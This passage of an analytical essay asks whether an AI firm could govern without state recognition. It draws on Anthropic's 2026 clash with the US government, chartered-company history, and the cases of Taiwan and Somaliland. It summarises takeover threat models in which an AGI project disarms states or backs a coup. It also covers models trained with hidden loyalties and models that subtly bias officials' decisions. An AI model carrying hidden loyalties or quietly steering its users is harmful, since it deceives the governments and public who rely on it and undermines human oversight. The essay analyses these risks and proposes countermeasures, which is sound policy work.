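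The biggest simplification is holding revenue flat. Third-quarter revenue was about 47 per cent higher than the previous quarter's, which implies about $11.6 billion in the second quarter. If Anthropic had lost 25 per cent of its third-quarter revenue, it would still have taken in slightly more than in the second quarter, when it made an operating profit. But its costs had risen since then, mainly because of expensive short-term computing contracts. It could let those expire, though long-term commitments would be harder to escape.

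A brief ban would therefore probably be survivable. A long one would be more dangerous, because investors are paying for expected growth and might stop investing just when the company needed their money to cover lost revenue. The East India Company had the same problem in 1772, when its sales and credit failed together. An AI firm with no employees would face much the same risk, since it would still have to pay for computing.

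### What governments need from firms

Governments also depend on AI firms, so using these powers harms the governments themselves. Michael called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model." After declaring Claude a risk, the department required Anthropic to keep supplying it for up to six months. Phillips reports that the military kept using Claude in operations that included strikes on Iran. According to the company's complaint, Hegseth had called the technology "exquisite."

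The Pentagon found substitutes in about seven months. Michael told reporters that users of Maven, the military's main system for analysing intelligence, liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in saying the change had gone well. Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government systems. But the official blamed this on the Pentagon's platform, which lacked features such as the ability to build agents, and did not say the replacement models were worse.

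*Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, argues that AI is shifting power from governments to companies. It reports that by 2022 industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford's AI index tracked. It also compares today's technology firms to the East India Company, which it says controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century. That figure is hard to believe, since the company lost its monopoly of the Indian trade in 1813. The essay is right that governments rely on companies to build the leading models, but the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market without needing the ability to build it.

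Singh and Reuel describe the relationship better, sorting dealings between states and firms into four modes by whether power grows or erodes, and looking at politics, economics and technology separately. The contracts of 2025 strengthened both sides, because the military gained a tool and the firms gained money and prestige. The blacklisting hurt both, because Anthropic lost a customer and the Pentagon had to replace a model it was using in a war. Firms also try to shape the rules that bind them. Anthropic spent nearly $2 million lobbying on export controls and other subjects in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026), but it was still subject to the June order.

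The framework helps identify who gains and who loses, but not by how much, and Singh and Reuel acknowledge that they studied only a few cases among great powers. In 2026 the US government could hurt Anthropic more quickly than Anthropic could hurt the government, largely because other firms sold models that could do the same work. Michael said he wanted several suppliers so that the military would not be stuck with a model that had fallen behind. Having several suppliers also stops any one from dictating terms to the Pentagon, as long as their models are about equally good.

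## Whether an AI firm could rule without recognition

Withholding recognition or permission from a firm matters only while it needs something the refusing states control or has reason to fear their soldiers. The Commerce Department could take Anthropic's best models off the market in June 2026 because Anthropic sold them to customers within reach of American law. The Scots at Darien needed food from English colonies, but James Brooke got most of what he needed in Borneo and could govern Sarawak without British recognition.

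No AI firm today is in Brooke's position. But the automation argument is about AI far more capable than today's, which could do the work of miners, engineers and soldiers. With such AI, a firm might make the things it now needs permission to buy. It might overpower the states that refused it, or become so useful that they could not do without it. It might also gain control of a government that other states already recognise. If any of these worked, a refusal would no longer do the firm much harm, even though automation replaces only labour.

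### Making everything itself

A firm with its own automated mines, power stations, chip plants and robot factories would have little use for customers, lenders or suppliers. The best reason to think such a firm is possible is that most of what a firm buys is somebody's labour. A gas turbine is expensive mainly because people must be paid to design, machine and install it. If robots did all that work, and also built more robots, the firm would need only land, minerals and energy.

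Robots may become cheap enough to replace human workers, but they would also have to be able to do the work. Forethought cites a rough 2025 estimate by Benjamin Todd that a humanoid robot cost about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. Forethought adds that matching people at every physical task would take significant technological progress.

The firm would have to build all this before anyone decided to stop it, so its chances would depend heavily on how fast it could grow. If it started with a thousandth of its home state's industrial capacity, and the state's capacity stayed the same, it would have to double about ten times to catch up. That would take ten years if it doubled every year, or ten months if it doubled every month. The Pentagon needed about seven months to replace Claude, and the Commerce Department's export order took effect almost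 at once. Governments would have many chances to act against a firm that doubled every year, but perhaps only one or two if it doubled every month.

Monthly doubling is hard to imagine given how long things take to build now. TSMC announced its first Arizona chip plant in May 2020 and started volume production there at the end of 2024. Robots working day and night would build faster, perhaps much faster, but they would still have to wait for ore, permits and the first set of machines.

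Those first machines are the main difficulty, because a firm trying to become self-sufficient depends on others most at the beginning, when it has to buy everything it cannot yet make. Each ASML machine that prints advanced chips contains more than 100,000 parts from thousands of suppliers, and the Dutch government can block its export. The firm would therefore need permission from several states to become independent of them, and while it sought that permission, they could watch its mines and chip plants go up on satellite images.

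Almost all land also belongs to some state. In 2000 a company called HavenCo tried to get around this by putting servers on Sealand, a wartime gun platform off the English coast whose occupants had declared it independent. Britain never recognised Sealand, but it hardly needed to act against HavenCo. The company relied on an internet connection through Britain, attracted few customers and closed in 2008.

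A completely self-sufficient firm would still be vulnerable to attack. Others could bomb its factories or seize them, and a firm that produced everything would be well worth seizing. It would have to be able to defend itself, possibly against several states at once.

### Overpowering the states that refuse

The case that a single AI project could rule without recognition starts with who controls the AI. According to Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a research note labelled as work in progress, the first project to build AGI (AI about as capable as people in all areas) would have to decide what its systems should be loyal to, and by default its governing board would have the final say. If the AI then improved itself quickly enough, the project might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to dominate the rest of the world. It might automate more than 99 per cent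 of the economy, raise an army very fast, disarm other powers without bloodshed and prevent anyone else from building a rival system.

According to the note, this is speculative and depends on how fast the AI improves, how long the improvement lasts, and how far the project can manage without outsiders. The last condition raises the problem of self-sufficiency again, because a project that has to buy another million chips from TSMC halfway through can be stopped at that point.

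A firm that met all three conditions could ignore a refusal to recognize it. It would probably not have to do so for long, since governments tend to come to terms with whoever is in control, as Britain eventually did with Brooke. Its robot soldiers, unlike Hume's mamelukes, would have no opinions for their ruler to worry about, unless somebody had trained them to refuse unlawful orders.

The obvious objection is that other states may have comparable AI. A lead of a few months gives a firm overwhelming force only if AI is improving so quickly that a few months of progress match decades of ordinary weapons research. Even then, the firm would have to deal with existing nuclear weapons, some of them on submarines designed to be hard to find. It would need to be almost certain of disabling them all, because it could lose everything it owned through a single mistake. Forethought, writing about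 government projects, expects that states could preserve a balance of power by threatening war, or by cutting off the parts needed to make chips, until the leading country gave them access to its model weights. The same threats ought to work better against a company, which has no nuclear weapons and no allies bound by treaty to defend it.

Force is also a poor way to get some of the things a firm needs. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that ASML and TSMC could disable their most advanced machines remotely if China invaded Taiwan. A firm that seized a chip plant might likewise be unable to use its machines.

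### Whether the home state would step in

Forethought's note compares AGI projects run by a private company, a single government and a group of governments, and argues that the company is the least likely to end up as a world government. The company's home state starts with far more military power, can monitor the company, and can take it over by force, or threaten to, once the danger is clear. If the first AGI project is private, then according to the note, the government would probably intervene and end up running it anyway, though in haste and without other countries.

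Governments have seized companies for much smaller reasons. In April 1944 the Roosevelt administration took over the Chicago premises of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order company that had defied a wartime labour board, and two soldiers carried its chairman, Sewell Avery, out of his office. In 1952 President Truman had his commerce secretary seize most of the American steel industry to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later, the Supreme Court made him return the mills because Congress had not authorised the seizure. Both takeovers happened quickly, but the steel case shows that a government may be able to seize a company without having the legal right to keep it.

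The government would also have the better claim to power. Forethought writes that governments have "far more legitimacy than companies to exercise political power." Corporate boards were neither designed nor tested for holding such power, whereas democracies have some experience with it. By default, a privately built AGI would be under the control of the chief executive or the company's governance arrangements. Even if the board had formal control, the chief executive might outwit the directors, collude with them or ignore them once the AGI was running. If the governance arrangements held, the largest shareholders would in effect hold power over the world.

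This legitimacy would matter during a takeover. The soldiers and police sent to a data centre would still be people, at least at first, and more likely to obey a president than a chief executive. Judges and electricity companies would probably cooperate with the president for the same reason.

A highly automated firm might be easier to take over than an ordinary one. An AI workforce would not resign, as many of the East India Company's European soldiers did when the Crown took them over. The government could also copy the model weights and run them on its own computers, which it could not do with TSMC's engineers. It would lose this advantage if the firm had trained its systems to obey the firm's executives regardless of who legally owned the systems, which is one reason Forethought's earlier work on coups recommends auditing models for hidden loyalties.

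Those who think a firm could escape intervention argue that it could act quickly and in secret. In Cotra's scenario, a company keeps its best systems to itself while they improve one another, which leaves the government very little time to react. The government might not even know that it needed to react. Forethought pointed out in April 2025 that developers did not have to disclose what their internal models could do, and that a few executives might have much more powerful AI than anyone outside realised. California has since required large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal models, but the developers do the assessments themselves. The federal arrangement of June 2026 covers models that a company wants to release, so it might not reveal one that a company meant to keep to itself.

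A firm that kept its best models secret would lose the revenue from selling them, though. Anthropic covers most of its costs with revenue from customers. Such a firm would need either very patient investors or another way to make money, such as using the models to trade or to design drugs. Large profits from an unexplained source would also attract attention.

The disagreement is mostly about how long a firm with AI capable enough to threaten a state would need to build the weapons and factories to carry out the threat. Outsiders might not notice the AI's capability, but they would be much less likely to miss the weapons and factories. If the build-up takes years, the home state will probably win, because it needs only to notice and send some soldiers. If it takes weeks, or if the firm can do serious harm through computers alone, the state might not win. Past industrial build-ups suggest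 it would take years, but they all depended on human labour, so they are weak evidence about one that did not.

A government could also see what was happening and choose to do nothing, perhaps because it relied on the firm to stay ahead of a foreign rival or because the firm's friends were in office. Parliament knew a great deal about the East India Company's conduct in Bengal for years before it did much about it.

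A government that intervened successfully would end the company's bid for power, but this might not protect anyone else, because the government would then control the AI. Forethought recognises this and would prefer a coalition of democracies to a single government, so that the others could oppose any member that became more authoritarian. It also recommends giving countries outside the coalition a large share of the benefits and credible assurances about their sovereignty, because countries that expected to lose everything might steal the weights or bomb the project.

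### Taiwan and Somaliland

A firm that could not make refusal harmless to itself might try to make it too damaging for everyone else. Taiwan is the usual evidence that a government can prosper this way. It has formal diplomatic relations with only 12 governments, according to Greater Belize Media's *Taiwan's Shrinking Circle of Allies Includes Belize* (2026), down from 22 in 2016. In September its government began another annual campaign for admission to the United Nations, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan launches annual campaign for U.N. inclusion* (2026). Yet it exported goods worth $758 billion in the first ten months of 2026, almost 50 per cent more than a year earlier, according to finance ministry figures in EconoTimes' *Taiwan’s October Exports Set Record at US$96.76 Billion as Tech Shipments Surge* (2026). Most of its exports are electronics, and demand for AI equipment is driving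 the growth. Mainland China and Hong Kong bought 23.8 per cent of these exports, even though Beijing presses other governments not to recognise Taiwan.

Taiwan has little access to official international finance but plenty of private money. It is not a member of the International Monetary Fund, which lends to countries in currency crises. In September the American congresswoman Young Kim urged Washington to support its admission (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. lawmaker Kim urges Washington to support Taiwan's IMF membership*, 2026). Taiwan does belong to the Asian Development Bank, but under a name it has objected to for forty years. In June a legislative committee froze nearly a quarter of Taiwan's planned 2026 contribution in protest (Focus Taiwan, *Legislature freezes part of Taiwan's ADB donation over designation*, 2026). Taiwan can do without an IMF loan because its central bank holds foreign reserves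 of just under $600 billion. Foreign portfolio investors' holdings in Taiwan were worth 292 per cent of those reserves (EconoTimes, *Taiwan’s Foreign Reserves Fall Below $600 Billion in Second Monthly Drop*, 2026), or roughly $1.7 trillion.

Somaliland, which broke away from Somalia in 1991, has had a much harder time. It has had its own administration, security forces and institutions ever since, but for more than thirty years no state recognised it. Israel did so on 26 December 2025, and the two later exchanged ambassadors, according to Idaan's *Anticipation Deficit* (2026), an openly partisan paper. As of October 2026, Israel was still the only state to recognise it, allAfrica's *Somalie* (2026) reported. That month President Trump called Somaliland "a totally different country" at a rally in Ohio, though allAfrica's *Somalia* (2026) noted that he was not announcing recognition. Six weeks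 later the United States reaffirmed that it regards Somaliland as part of Somalia, according to Garowe Online's *U.S. Reaffirms Recognition of Somalia’s Sovereignty, Including Somaliland* (2026).

Somaliland's government cannot join the IMF or the World Bank, so it cannot borrow from either. When creditors agreed in 2023 to cancel most of Somalia's foreign debt, they dealt with the government in Mogadishu. Somaliland's income comes largely from livestock exports, money sent home by relatives abroad, and customs duties collected at the port of Berbera. It occasionally attracts private investors, such as the Dubai company DP World, which agreed in 2016 to invest up to $442 million in the port. In 2018 Somalia's parliament voted to ban DP World from the country, but the company kept building.

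Non-recognition can explain only part of Somaliland's poverty, since Somalia has a UN seat and is poor too. But investors in Berbera have to worry whether a foreign court will accept a contract with Somaliland's government, and a government that only one state recognises has trouble reassuring them.

The political scientist Nicholas Eubank argued in 2012 that lack of recognition made Somaliland's government depend more on the people it ruled. It could get so little foreign aid that it had to bargain with local merchants and clans for revenue, and they demanded a more representative government in return. An automated firm cut off by other states would not face this pressure, because it could raise its revenue from machines.

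Taiwan is a less encouraging precedent for an AI firm than its exports suggest. Its government represented China at the UN until 1971, and most of its treaties, laws and commercial ties developed while major powers still recognised it. When the United States switched recognition to Beijing in 1979, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which required American courts to keep treating Taiwan much like a foreign state, so it could still sue and keep its property. Maduro's board had no such statute to rely on in London. Congress was not protecting a supply of advanced chips, because TSMC was not founded until 1987. Taiwan became an indispensable chip supplier later, helped by the legal standing it already had.

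Being indispensable has neither brought Taiwan recognition nor removed the military threat from China. Taiwan has lost ten diplomatic partners during the years in which its chips became most important. The chip industry's value also makes it worth capturing, although some Taiwanese call it a "silicon shield" on the theory that nobody would risk destroying it.

A firm's usefulness also gives its customers a reason to look for other suppliers. Washington subsidised TSMC's Arizona plants because it did not want to depend on Taiwan. Copying an AI model's abilities has so far been much easier than copying a chip plant. An AI firm would therefore have to stay well ahead of every competitor for years, and persuade its home state not to end its dependence on the firm by seizing the model's weights. If it did both, it could probably get the practical benefits of recognition as Taiwan does, through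 special laws and unofficial offices. Those arrangements would still depend on permission, which a legislature could withdraw.

### Taking over a recognised government

The people who run an AI firm would not need a new state if they could control an existing one. Forethought argues that advanced AI could allow a very small group to do this, even in an established democracy, and considers heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects the most likely to try. It also thinks companies and governments could make the risk very low if they start on countermeasures now. These include training models to refuse to help with a coup, having outsiders audit the models, buying military AI from several suppliers and limiting how much of it any one person can direct.

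The attraction for a would-be ruler is that a state keeps its treaties, debts and memberships when its government changes. This is true even when the change is violent. Federico Tinoco seized power in Costa Rica in 1917, and neither Britain nor the United States ever recognised his government. After he fell, Costa Rica cancelled his contracts, including some with British companies. The dispute went to William Howard Taft, the American chief justice, as arbitrator. He held in 1923 that Tinoco had really governed the country, so his acts could bind it whether or not Britain had recognised him. (The British companies lost anyway. One of them, a bank, had lent money that it knew was for Tinoco and his brother.)

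Many states no longer formally recognise new governments. Britain announced in 1980 that it would recognise only states, and would decide whether to deal with whoever governed them. It made an exception for Juan Guaidó in Venezuela. A new government usually inherits its predecessor's embassies and bank accounts without anyone having to approve the transfer.

Other states can object if a takeover is obvious enough. After Myanmar's army overthrew the elected government in 2021, the UN repeatedly put off deciding who should represent the country, and the old government's ambassador kept the seat for years. But a military coup is a definite event that foreign governments can react to. If elections were still held and courts still sat while a few people and the AI systems they controlled made the real decisions, it would be hard to say when the government had stopped being legitimate.

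Whoever controlled the country would still need recognition, because they would lose a great deal if foreign courts stopped enforcing the state's contracts or foreign banks froze its reserves. But other states would have recognized the country itself long before the takeover. To use recognition as a restraint, they would have to withdraw it, which is much harder than never granting it. Britain and the Dutch Republic could oppose the Ostend Company by continuing to refuse it recognition. A government that cut off an established state would hurt its own exporters, strand its citizens abroad and punish a population that had not chosen its rulers. Leopold's critics faced this difficulty even with the Congo, which was weak and poor. It would be far greater with the United States, because so much of the world's trade is conducted in dollars and the American government can veto UN Security Council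 resolutions.

The East India Company ruled Bengal behind a nawab in much the same way, but it was still subject to Parliament. A firm that controlled its own home state would have no such superior, since it would write its own charter. The fourth premise would still be true, because the automated company would depend on a state, but that dependence would not limit the company if the state did what it wanted.

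Recognition offers almost no protection at that point, and the remaining checks are domestic. They depend on soldiers and officials being able to refuse orders, and on courts and legislatures being able to find out what the AI systems are for. Automation directly weakens the first check, the ability to refuse. Most of Forethought's countermeasures are meant to rebuild it in software and procurement rules. They have to be in place before a small group controls the government, because that group could cancel them.

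### Influence without territory

All of this assumes that a firm would want to govern. Formal sovereignty, a recognised title to rule a territory, is expensive. Governing helped to bankrupt the Dutch East India Company, whereas the Hudson's Bay Company survived for a century and a half after its territorial rule ended. A firm interested in money, or in shaping how the world develops, might well prefer to let governments pay for roads and pensions while it influenced their decisions.

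Even without AI, companies have exercised political power without being recognised as rulers. In 1911 Samuel Zemurray, an American banana exporter, helped a former president of Honduras, Manuel Bonilla, return to power by paying for a ship and weapons. Zemurray then received land and tax exemptions. He didn't need to be recognised as ruler because the country already had a recognised government, whose president owed him a favour. In 2022 Elon Musk made a decision about a war as a supplier, when he refused a Ukrainian request to switch on his company's Starlink satellite internet near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships.

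AI could extend this sort of influence considerably. If ministries in dozens of countries used one firm's models to draft laws, analyse intelligence and advise on budgets, the firm could affect many decisions by adjusting what the models recommended. Officials might never notice a small, consistent bias. The firm would hold no territory and claim no public powers, so foreign ministries would have no claim to recognise or refuse.

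An ordinary company already has much of what Somaliland wants. It can own property, borrow money and sue in most countries. Even with a robot army, most firms would lose more than they gained by declaring themselves sovereign, because they would put those abilities at risk and turn governments that are now customers into rivals.

A firm that chose influence would remain more legally dependent on states than one that tried to rule. It would need licences, government contracts and the protection of courts in every country where it operated, and any of those countries could take them away. They might not do so, because the officials deciding would be using the firm's products, possibly to help make that decision. The Pentagon had other suppliers to turn to when it dropped Claude, but a government with only one usable supplier would find it much harder to use the same legal power.
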